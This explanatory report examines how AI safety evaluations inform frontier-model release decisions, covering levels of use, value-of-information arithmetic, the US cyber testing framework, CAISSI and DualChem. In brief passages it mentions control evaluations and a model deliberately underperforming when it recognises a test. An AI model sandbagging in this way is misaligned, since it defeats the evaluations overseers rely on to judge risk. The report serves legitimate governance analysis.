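# Tracking which AI safety evaluations inform release decisions

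## What does it mean for a safety evaluation to inform a release decision?

A safety evaluation is a test run to judge the risk of using an AI model. It may measure what the model can do, what it tends to do, or how well safeguards keep it from doing certain things. Companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, run many such tests before they release a new one. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deployment, and regulators have begun to treat them as their main empirical basis for oversight.

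Published scores don't show whether an evaluation affected the release decision. One developer may release a model only because it did well on a test, while another may run the same test, publish the same score and release its model as planned without acting on the result.

### The tests and the decisions

Four kinds of test recur in safety evaluations. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) likens it to a standardized exam, since anyone can give it to two models and compare the scores. One well-known example, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer code. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try any means they can devise to elicit harmful behaviour from the model. In a human uplift study,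 some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, and the difference in their success is the uplift. A safeguard test checks whether a determined user can get past the protections around a model, such as its training to refuse certain requests or a filter that screens its answers. Grey and Segerie also describe a related test, the control evaluation, in which the model itself works against the safety measures.

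These tests vary in the resources they require and the conclusions they can support. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice mainly among the forum's member companies, describes benchmarks as quick but limited. Expert red-teaming and uplift studies take more people and time but give evidence closer to real conditions. A developer can therefore start with benchmarks and run more demanding tests only if needed. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer has already judged safe enough, the inquiry can end there. Otherwise, the developer looks for a bottleneck, meaning a skill that would-be attackers need but currently lack (such as laboratory technique among novices), and tests whether the model supplies it. If no bottleneck remains, novices work through a simulation of an attack's core steps,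 with and without the model. The Forum cautions that real assessments often run these stages in parallel or revisit them. Even when a benchmark score has no direct bearing on the release, it can lead the developer to run a more demanding test.

A safety framework sets the consequences of evaluation results. It is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological or chemical weapon. In April 2025 the Forum listed frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. When a developer releases a model, it usually also publishes a safety report on the model's testing and risks, called a system card, model card or model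 report.

In a release decision, a developer can choose to continue training the model, use it only inside the company, restrict it to certain customers or functions, release it, delay it or withdraw it. A test result may also change the terms of a release without changing its date, for instance by leading the developer to add a filter. Anyone who claims that a test informed a release therefore has to say which of these choices it informed.

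### Five levels of use

An evaluation can matter to a decision in five degrees, and each calls for its own evidence.

| Level | What it means | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Someone carried out the test on this model | Logs or dated results that name the version of the model |
| Reported | The result reached people outside the testing team | A safety report, or an internal memo with its list of recipients |
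| Considered | The people deciding took the result into account while the choice was still open | Meeting papers and minutes from before the decision; accounts by those present |
| Cited as a reason | The people deciding named the result as a ground for their choice | A dated statement of reasons that mentions the result |
| Decisive | A different result would have led to a different decision | A rule, set before the test, that ties results to actions; a plan that changed when the result came in |

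A log that lists an evaluation as "run" should identify the model version tested, because otherwise readers can't tell whether anyone tested the version that was released. Developers test several versions during training, and the Forum points out that a benchmark may reveal little about an early version before fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a raw model for use. The log should also distinguish results "reported" to the public from those reported to the company's own management.

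The levels also do not form a strict order. A result can stop a launch and never be made public. A company can also cite a result as a reason for its decision when the result played no part, because the people giving the reasons have an interest in how the decision looks.

It is hard to establish that a result was "considered". A memo in the meeting papers shows that the result was available, but not that anybody took it in. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The paper argues that a good safety case used to be a sign that its makers understood the system. Time pressure and AI-written documents weaken that inference, because a safety case can now be coherent even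 if nobody understands it.

Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker sign a Personal Understanding Statement, which briefly argues that they understand enough to make this particular decision. Tests would support the claim by checking whether the person can explain the safety argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The statement would also list what the person does not understand and whether that matters. Barrett and colleagues worked through an example in which a fictional robotics company wants an AI agent to write its product code, and found that it was possible to devise the tests. Nobody has taken them yet, so we don't know whether busy executives would accept the procedure. Meeting minutes that record someone questioning a result would be weaker evidence of understanding, but much easier to keep.

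Calling an evaluation "decisive" raises a different difficulty, because it means that the opposite result would have led to a different decision, which nobody can observe. A change of plan just after a result arrives is good evidence, though a rival's launch or a lawyer's warning in the same week could also explain it. A rule that the developer wrote down beforehand is good evidence too, if the developer has a history of following it when doing so was against its interests.

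### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Public policy researchers ran into the same problem half a century ago. *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* (Alkin and King, 2016) recounts that the US Congress funded many social programmes in the 1960s and required evaluations of them, but many of the reports went unused. Researchers trying to define "use" came to distinguish three kinds. The distinction is often attributed to Carol Weiss, an evaluation scholar at Harvard, but the paper credits three people who published in 1977. Robert Rich separated instrumental use, where officials could document how a finding entered a specific decision, from conceptual use, where a finding changed their thinking without leading to an identifiable action. Weiss expanded on conceptual use and called it enlightenment. Karin Knorr added symbolic use, where an official announces a study instead of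 acting, or publicly cites findings to support a decision made on other grounds.

The five levels record how far a result got in the decision process, while these three types describe how it was used. A decisive result is instrumental by definition. A result that was "considered" may be instrumental or conceptual, and one "cited as a reason" may be any of the three.

Alkin and King reproduce an example from the policy researcher Donald Pelz that is easily adapted to AI releases. If a company's leadership planned to hold a model back but releases it after reading a reassuring uplift study, the use is instrumental. If the leadership had already decided to release the model and the study only made it more confident, the use is conceptual. If the company then quotes the study to a legislative committee, the use is symbolic. In each case, the company could write in its safety report that the study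 supported the decision to release.

Symbolic use need not involve bad faith. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, her 1987 address to the American Evaluation Association, Weiss observed that officials commission studies and cite evidence partly to show colleagues and the public that they decide well. She listed four functions of evaluation: warning that something is going wrong, guiding improvements, offering a new way to conceive of the problem, and mobilizing support for a proposal. She also doubted that there is always a decision to influence. Many decisions, she said, accrete as small steps in separate offices close off options, until there is a course of action that nobody formally chose. A model launch could take shape this way, through steps such as setting a marketing date and making a promise to a customer, and a test result that arrived afterwards would have little left to influence.

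How much use of evaluations one finds depends heavily on what counts as use. Weiss and the evaluator Michael Patton argued about this in 1987. Weiss asked whether an evaluation had been the only basis for a decision, or at least the overriding one. Patton also counted weaker influence, so he found more use. Alkin later attributed the disagreement largely to the cases they had studied, which were big agencies and legislatures for Weiss and small local programmes with few people in charge for Patton. In terms of the five levels, Weiss was counting near "decisive" and Patton from roughly "considered" upwards. Recording the levels separately lets readers apply either standard.

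Instrumental use may be more common in AI than Weiss found it to be in government. Her 1979 article, as summarized in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists the conditions that must all hold before a commissioned study directly affects a decision. The decision must be well defined, with identifiable people responsible for it, and must depend at least partly on information. The research must fit the circumstances of the decision, reach clear and well-supported findings, arrive in time, be understandable to its readers and not conflict with strong political interests. A model release meets the first few conditions better than welfare reform does. It is less likely to meet the later ones, because the findings are often ambiguous, the schedule is short and the commercial interest in launching is large. Weiss thought that direct effects were mostly on narrow, low-level decisions.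 If the same is true of AI, an evaluation is more likely to change how a filter is set than to cancel a launch. Conaway, who has spent her career between research and policy, also judges conceptual use far more common than instrumental use.

### What a result is worth to a decision

Decision theory gives the idea of a decisive test a precise form. The value of information is the expected payoff of the best choice made after seeing a result, minus the expected payoff of the best choice made without it:

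V = Σᵣ P(r) · maxₐ E[u(a) | r] − maxₐ E[u(a)]

Here r ranges over the possible results, P(r) is the probability of each result, a ranges over the available choices, and E[u(a)] is the expected payoff of choice a. Leaving aside the test's cost, V cannot be negative, because the decision-maker can ignore the result. V is zero when the same choice is best for every possible result.

In an invented example, a developer gains 10 by releasing a safe model, loses 200 by releasing a dangerous one, and gets 0 by holding the model back. A test flags 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones. With these payoffs, the developer should release whenever the probability of danger is below 1 in 21 (about 4.8%), where the expected gain equals the expected loss.

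Suppose first that the developer puts the chance of danger at 10% before testing. Releasing without a test has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so the developer would hold the model back and get 0. With the test, the developer can release only if the model passes. The probability that the model is safe and passes is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the probability that it is dangerous and passes is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The expected payoff is therefore 0.72 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 5.2, compared with 0 without the test, so the test is worth 5.2.

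If the starting chance of danger is 1% instead, releasing without a test has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9. A flag raises the chance of danger to about 4.3%, which is still below the 4.8% break-even point. The developer would release the model whatever the result, so the test is worth 0.

| | 10% chance of danger at the start | 1% chance of danger at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice without the test | Hold (0) | Release (7.9) |
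| Chance of danger if the test clears the model | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Chance of danger if the test flags the model | 33% | 4.3% |
| Best choice if cleared | Release | Release |
| Best choice if flagged | Hold | Release |
| Expected payoff with the test | 5.2 | 7.9 |
| Value of the test | 5.2 | 0 |

If the test clears the model, both developers release it and can publish the same score. The score determined the first developer's decision but had no effect on the second's, and a reader can't tell which is which from the score alone. The difference comes from the estimate each developer held before the test. With these payoffs, the test can change the decision only if that estimate is between about 1.1% and 28.6%. Below that range the developer releases the model whatever the result, and above it the developer holds the model back.

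The payoffs matter as much as the estimate. If the second developer rated the harm at −250 instead of −200, a flag would stop its release and the test would be worth a little under 0.3. If the first developer expected to bear only 10 of the 200 units of harm itself, with others bearing the rest, it would release even after a flag. To infer from a score whether the test informed the decision, an outsider would have to know all of this, and developers seldom quantify it even for themselves.

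Counting blocked launches would therefore miss most uses of the evaluation. For the first developer, the model passes the test 73% of the time, and each pass changes the decision from "hold" to "release". A flag leaves the model unreleased, as it would have been without the test, but it is also decisive because a pass would have led to a release.

An idle test can still be worth running. The flagged model in the 1% case is still released, but its developer now has reason to look harder at the next one, which is conceptual use in Rich's sense. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on evaluation and experiments in digital products, argues that each evaluation needs a clear role in decision-making, but that this role need not be to decide whether to launch. A test of one debugging task may just help developers fix a coding agent. Other tests serve as guardrails, where a rare but damaging failure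 can block a launch even though average quality has improved.

The 90% and 80% in the example are generous assumptions about the test's accuracy. A result multiplies the odds of danger by the ratio between its probability if the model is dangerous and its probability if the model is safe, so a pass in the invented example divides the odds by eight. Kaur uses the same arithmetic for a benchmark of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers, and asks how well this result distinguishes a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts from one that misbehaves once in 2,000. It multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which barely changes them. For the developer who starts at 10%, the chance of danger would fall only to about 7.9%, and the model would still not be released.

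The same clean result is much more informative about more common harms. If the question is whether the model misbehaves once in 100 prompts or once in 200, Kaur's figures imply that the result cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. The developer who started with a 10% probability of the higher rate would lower it to 0.8% and release the model. A benchmark can therefore settle a release decision that depends on frequent harms but have no effect on one that depends on rare catastrophic harms. The calculation assumes the prompts are roughly independent trials, and Kaur does not claim to know which real categories of harm are that rare, since hardly anyone has measured the rates.

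The formula itself assumes that the developer can act on what it learns. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one company's deployed AI agents, treats evaluation as valuable only when a repair depends on it. Findings arrived every two weeks for five months, while the production system changed three times. This suggests that the capacity to fix problems was scarcer than information about what to fix. However, the paper notes that a policy of bundling many changes into a few deployments would produce the same pattern. The number of changes made after an evaluation, like the evaluation's scores, is therefore consistent with more than one explanation of what happened.

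### When several tests agree

Developers rarely rely on one test, and this complicates the definition of "decisive". Suppose the developer who starts with a 10% chance of danger runs three tests, each as accurate as the one above, with unrelated errors. If all three clear the model, the chance of danger drops to about 0.02%, and the developer releases it. If any one of the three had flagged the model, the chance would have been about 0.8% and the developer would still have released it, so no single test was decisive. Yet the developer would have held the model back without any tests, or if two had flagged it, which would have put the chance of danger at 22%.

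This is like a committee voting three to nil, where no single member's vote changed the outcome but the committee still decided it. With these numbers, all three tests agree 54% of the time, and whenever they do, anyone who examines the tests one at a time will conclude that none of them affected the decision. Yet before anyone sees the results, the three tests together are worth 7.5, compared with 9 for a perfect test.

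Suppose the developer runs two tests and the model passes both. The developer would have released the model after running only one of them, because a single pass lowers the chance of danger to 1.4%. But if either test had flagged the model, the chance would have risen to 5.9% and the developer would not have released it. Each test is therefore "decisive", meaning that a different result would have changed the decision, even though leaving out that test alone would not have.

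Good practice makes such overlap more likely. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the tests in a suite, a set assembled for one risk decision, partly cover the same ground. A capable model can fail a particular task, and a weak one can pass it, for reasons that look random, so overlapping tests make it less likely that developers will read too much into one result. The paper adds that a single evaluation, even a very good one, rarely supports a meaningful conclusion. In a suite built on this advice, each test will look dispensable on its own. Anyone tracing the use of evaluations therefore has to ask whether the decision would have changed if the whole set had come out the other way, as well as asking about each test.

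The arithmetic above assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If three tests share a flaw, their agreement is weaker evidence. In the extreme case, they amount to one test run three times, and the chance of danger stays at 1.4%. Kaur raises one such possibility, that a model might recognize when it is being tested and underperform on purpose. A single policy like this would limit what any combination of tests could reveal.

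### Naming the decision before building the test

Much of the difficulty in establishing whether an evaluation was used comes from asking afterwards. Gekker and colleagues, who design evaluations at Pattern Labs, recommend settling this at the start. Before anyone writes a task, they identify who will use the result and which decision depends on it. This includes whether the result will be the only basis for allowing deployment, and whether experts will interpret it or an automatic system will turn it into a verdict. They then identify the threats of concern, the capabilities those threats depend on, and finally the threshold at which a capability becomes dangerous.

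They illustrate these steps with one example. An official deciding whether to allow the deployment of an AI system worries that software developers at power stations or similar sites, with no training in security, could use it to attack their own workplace. Because these insiders already know the site, the test excludes skill at scouting a target from outside but still includes the ability to move from one machine to the next inside the network. The threshold might then be that, in 10% of attempts, the system writes code that spreads through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server.

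The scoring also depends on the decision. Pass-or-fail scoring works when the concern is that a model might carry out a whole attack alone. Partial success matters when the model might assist a human attacker, but a pass-or-fail score would give zero to a model that completed nine-tenths of the attack and left the rest to its user.

Gekker and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that is reasonably easy to measure, corresponds closely to the threat, and lets experts looking at the results agree on whether the model has crossed it. They advise having disputes in the design phase, where they do far less damage than in the final assessment. These recommendations are practitioners' advice, and Gekker and colleagues say that experimental validation would be valuable future work.

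Writing down a threshold and its consequences in advance also helps outsiders track whether an evaluation informed a release decision. Suppose the official recorded in March what would happen if the system crossed the 10% threshold, the system scored 3% in May, and deployment went ahead in June. An outsider could then say with some confidence what would have happened if the system had scored 15%. This inference depends on the official's willingness to apply the rule, and it fails if the threshold changed between March and June. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports also state which decisions the results inform and which outcomes would trigger action.

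## Who approves AI evaluation methods?

Medical regulators review some measurement tools and accept them for a stated purpose, so a company that uses one doesn't have to justify it anew. As of December 2026, no public body appears to have done the same for an AI safety evaluation that developers could use in release decisions. The closest candidate is a classified US test of models' hacking abilities. But the same agency sets the test's threshold and decides which models cross it, and the test is meant to identify models that the government should see early.

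### Approval and weaker endorsements

An approved method is an evaluation method that a body other than its user has reviewed and accepted for a stated purpose. The method's context of use is that purpose and the conditions under which the acceptance holds. In a hypothetical example, a chemistry benchmark is accepted for deciding whether a chatbot needs a chemistry filter before public release. That acceptance would not extend to an AI agent that controls laboratory equipment, because the agent could do harm in ways the benchmark doesn't cover.

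Most endorsements of AI evaluations commit the endorser to much less.

| Kind of endorsement | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A developer names a test in its own safety framework | The developer intends to run the test | Whether anyone else considers the test valid |
| A government institute builds a test or helps to build it | The institute thinks the subject worth measuring | Which decisions the score can support |
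| A code asks for "state-of-the-art" methods | Signatories must keep up with the field | Which tests qualify |
| A standards body publishes guidance | There is a recommended way to run and report tests | Whether a particular test suits a particular decision |
| A reviewing body approves a method | The method is acceptable for a stated purpose | Whether anyone uses it |

If a developer's framework names the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy as its test for dangerous biological knowledge, outsiders can check whether the developer ran the test it promised, which helps with tracking. But this is a weak endorsement, because the developer chose the test and can replace it, perhaps with one that its next model is more likely to pass. Guidance from a standards body is more independent, but a developer can follow it fully while running a test that has no effect on the release decision.

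### The US testing framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

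The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, whose early access is meant to help them secure critical infrastructure.

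This process has some features of an approved method, including a public body in charge, a defined capability and a threshold with a consequence. However, its context of use is early government access. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a developer whose model crosses the threshold may still release it. The process also lacks an independent reviewer. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, which leaves no outside expert to catch errors.

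The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalized its voluntary AI testing framework. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official said only that the agencies had met their deadline and that talks on next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

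The timing of the review is also unclear. Semafor reported that the government was asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Under the order, the period is *up to* 30 days before the release to trusted partners, which could come well before the public launch. Semafor may have simplified the order, or the framework may go beyond it. Outsiders can't tell which without the framework's text.

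Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. Two weeks later, it narrowed its request in a court filing to four categories: the framework itself, the terms for participating in GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse; documents identifying the trusted partners; and the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

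*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, gives the fullest account of the refusal. On 30 October the government told the nonprofit that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. It supplied an index that describes each record without revealing its contents. The records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security. The government cited national security, a cybersecurity statute, commercial confidentiality and the privilege that protects internal deliberations. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether those grounds hold.

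The other 28 records are more informative. The index describes them as messages to AI laboratories, dated between 25 June and 17 September, that identify the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. If that description fits the earliest message, the government was already treating at least one model as covered five weeks before the date on the framework, and was helping decide who got the model first. Restricting a model to certain customers is a release decision. But the index doesn't show which test, if any, put the model in the covered category, so these records are evidence that the government was involved in a release, but not that an evaluation informed it.

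Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the administration now decides which companies may launch their models and which customers may use them. The index supports the claim about customers, at least for early access, but the order's text contradicts the claim about companies. A developer may still find it hard to refuse a request from national-security officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order "voluntary in form" but describes the classified benchmarks and the review window as substantial new machinery.

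Even if Protect Democracy wins in court, the tests might remain unknown, because the benchmarking process is classified and none of the four categories in the narrowed request covers it directly. The text of the framework might still describe the process.

### CAISSI stops publishing its assessments

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) has the most public experience of testing AI models of any federal body, but it has only a minor role in this process. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The order doesn't mention the centre, and its only role for NIST's director is as a channel for consulting the Commerce Secretary.

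About a week after the order was signed, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this account to unnamed people familiar with the matter, who also said the centre was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had urged the administration to preserve the centre's power.

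The pause outlasted the 60-day deadline. In November, three months after the White House declared the framework final, the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the news agency that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could let political or industry pressure alter the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

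The halt means that people tracking evaluations from outside can no longer see the "reported" level. The centre may still run a test and pass the result to a developer, who may act on it, but outsiders would know only if the developer described these steps.

### Guidance on how to test

The Associated Press description does not cover everything produced by NIST, the centre's parent institute. On 24 November NIST released a draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI helps people do a task. NIST had announced an earlier draft, on automated benchmarks, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It described that draft as preliminary and voluntary, and wrote that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

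A further draft, released in August, sets out a four-stage method that organizations can use to build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Customized tests may suit each organization's needs better, but if every developer builds its own, a reviewer would have to examine them one by one, and we would learn little from counting how many developers use each test.

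An approval of an evaluation method would need to specify which kind of accuracy the method measures. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's statistical guidance separates benchmark accuracy, the score on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, an estimate for the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model answers 67% of 600 questions correctly. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 67%, but if the questions are a random sample from a larger population, its generalized accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 71%. The model would meet a 65% release threshold for benchmark accuracy but might not meet it for generalized accuracy. NIST also recommends a family of statistical models that can measure this uncertainty more precisely, provided that the evaluator specifies them correctly.

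None of this guidance certifies a particular test, and nobody yet knows how much such guidance changes practice. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards*, published by NIST, Lane (2026) proposes a way to find out. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, AI standards often lack clear metrics, and the proposal uses a "theory of change", a model of the steps by which a standard should lead to its intended effects. Adoption would be an early step in any such model, so testing it would require finding out who had adopted the standard.

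### DualChem

In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from the partnership it began with CAISSI in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with.

DualChem consists of 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts curated the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are realistic and ambiguous, since the same process might make a useful material or a dangerous one. Earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests.

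Scale ran the benchmark on about 30 frontier models. They typically answered around half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Their assessments of the severity of a question's dual-use risk often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use for it. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

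High accuracy might justify limiting access to a model, and failure to refuse risky questions might justify adding a filter. However, no release decision is publicly known to have used DualChem, and FedScoop reports neither such a decision nor a threshold for acting on the results. The 30 models were probably already available to customers when Scale tested them. If so, the results came too late to inform their release, though developers could still have taken steps such as adding restrictions or withdrawing a model.

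Treating the score as a measure of uplift would be a stretch. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to learn how much a novice could gain from using a model. But the questions test how well the model answers, not whether a novice could follow the answers in a laboratory. A human uplift study would have to show how the score relates to what novices can do before a release rule could be based on it.

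CAISSI helped build DualChem, which is a stronger endorsement than a developer choosing to use the test. To approve the benchmark, CAISSI or another reviewer would have to specify which decisions it can support, for which kinds of model, and with what scoring. Scale leaves that step to the government. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

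### Europe, Britain and the standards bodies

EU law sets a general standard for evaluations without listing the tests that meet it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how signatories can meet this requirement. Its safety and security chapter calls for evaluations that are at least state of the art and gives examples of suitable types, including benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift studies and simulations.

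The Code also sets quality criteria for evaluations. An evaluation's result should be sound for the conditions of the test (internal validity) and hold outside them (external validity), and others should be able to reproduce the evaluation. These criteria leave room for methods to improve, which matters because a benchmark can become too easy within a year. They also let two companies run different biology tests on similar models and both claim to comply. Signatories report their methods to the Commission's AI Office, which could object to a weak test in an individual case, but that would not produce a public list of accepted tests.

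A harmonized standard would come closer to approval. European standards bodies write such standards at the Commission's request, and a developer that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. The Commission's original request for AI standards, in 2023, covered high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but not safety tests for frontier models.

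International standards have mostly dealt with organizations rather than evaluation methods. Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how organizations manage AI, but the certificate doesn't establish that the company's test for dangerous biological knowledge is valid. An international network of government AI institutes has worked more directly on measurement. NIST announced that the network had published key practices for measuring AI and a list of open questions, which suggests that its members do not consider the methods settled.

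The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, often before release. It also distributes Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations. Inspect helps different teams run the same test in the same way, but the institute does not vouch for every test people write with it. The institute is not a regulator, so its findings influence a release only if the developer chooses to act on them.

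### The case for hidden tests, and its limits

Keeping a test's questions secret helps prevent models from learning the test at the expense of the ability it is supposed to measure. Fenkell told FedScoop that models "overfit" in this way to widely distributed tests. Overfitting to a safeguard test makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model refuses 40% of dangerous requests, and its developer trains it on half of the questions in a public test until it refuses all of that half. If the training doesn't carry over to other requests, the model will refuse 70% of the test questions but still only 40% of other dangerous requests.

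That is a reason to hide the questions, but not the test's existence. Scale withholds DualChem's data but publishes its name, size and subject matter. NIST does something similar with a testbed it launched in July 2026, described in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on data the developers never see, using common metrics and scoring. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, so the testbed does not yet provide evidence for decisions about catastrophic risk. But it shows that a government agency can keep test data secret and still tell the public what its tests measure.

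Publishing a detailed cyber benchmark could reveal which attacks the government worries about or hopes to carry out. Semafor points out that knowing early what models can do may be strategically valuable for both attack and defence. The government also gives, as one reason for withholding the list of trusted partners, that it could expose developers' confidential customer lists. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported that, according to a White House spokesperson, the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" even unclassified details.

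Critics compare the framework with medicine approvals and car safety tests, which governments don't keep secret. Semafor's columnist thinks the comparison is premature because the science is too young for there to be much to hide, and likens today's AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s. This view has some support. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world, even in simple cases such as booking a flight. But immature methods need more outside scrutiny because they are more likely to contain mistakes. Aviation became safer as people learned from accidents, and outsiders can't learn from errors in a test they have never seen.

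Outsiders also can't count how often a secret method is used. They need at least a name and a version number to tell whether three developers relied on the same test. The government could publish an uninformative label for each classified benchmark and list the releases it applied to, without revealing the tasks or the threshold. Readers could then track the benchmark's use, although they would still have to take its quality on trust. Even a label carries some risk, because thieves can use an announcement that a model is "covered" to identify which model is worth stealing, but the government could delay the announcement until after the release.

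The Federation of American Scientists proposes a way to check quality in private. Federally funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would act as third-party assessors, and government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Federation argues that these centres have no stake in whether a model counts as covered, because they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they work under contract to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose tests they were reviewing.

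## How do evaluation results reach the people who decide?

No outside body approves the tests, so each developer chooses which results go to its executives and in what form. Outsiders learn how this reporting works mainly from the developers' published safety frameworks, and practice may differ from what the frameworks describe.

### From a checkpoint to a published summary

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and tests some of them. The table shows how one result, such as a score on a biology test, gets from a checkpoint to the public. The details vary between developers, and a small company might merge several steps.

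| Step | Document | Who sees it | Where the trail can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a checkpoint | Entry in a training log | Training and testing teams | Later training changes the model and nobody repeats the test |
| Run the test | Transcripts, scores and settings | Testing team | The results stay in a private tool |
| Interpret the score | Analyst's note, if anyone writes one | Testing team and subject experts | The experts agree in conversation and leave no note |
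| Write an internal report | Risk report or safety case | Reviewers and executives | The summary drops a caveat |
| Advise | Recommendation from a review group | Executives | The group discusses the evidence aloud and records only its conclusion |
| Decide | Approval, perhaps with reasons | Executives and board | The approval doesn't mention particular results |
| Publish | Safety report | Everyone | The report gives the score but not its role in the decision |

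The first break, which is easy to miss, occurs when a developer tests one version of a model and releases another. Suppose a developer has decided that a score of 50% on the biology test calls for a stronger filter. A checkpoint from early March scores 47%. The developer trains the model for three more weeks and releases it without repeating the test, although the finished model would have scored 54%. The 47% in the safety report is accurate for the checkpoint but not for the model customers use. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes that it "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed, so it hasn't committed to running them.

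A score also depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's abilities, which developers call elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic disclosed these limitations in an internal Capability Report and thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. Someone with the internal report could discount the affected scores, but readers of the public review couldn't, because it didn't say which tests were affected.

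The same review found that testers had replaced the autonomy tasks specified in the policy with others that Anthropic considered better. The change may well have improved the testing, but a count based on the policy would include a use of the original tasks that didn't happen.

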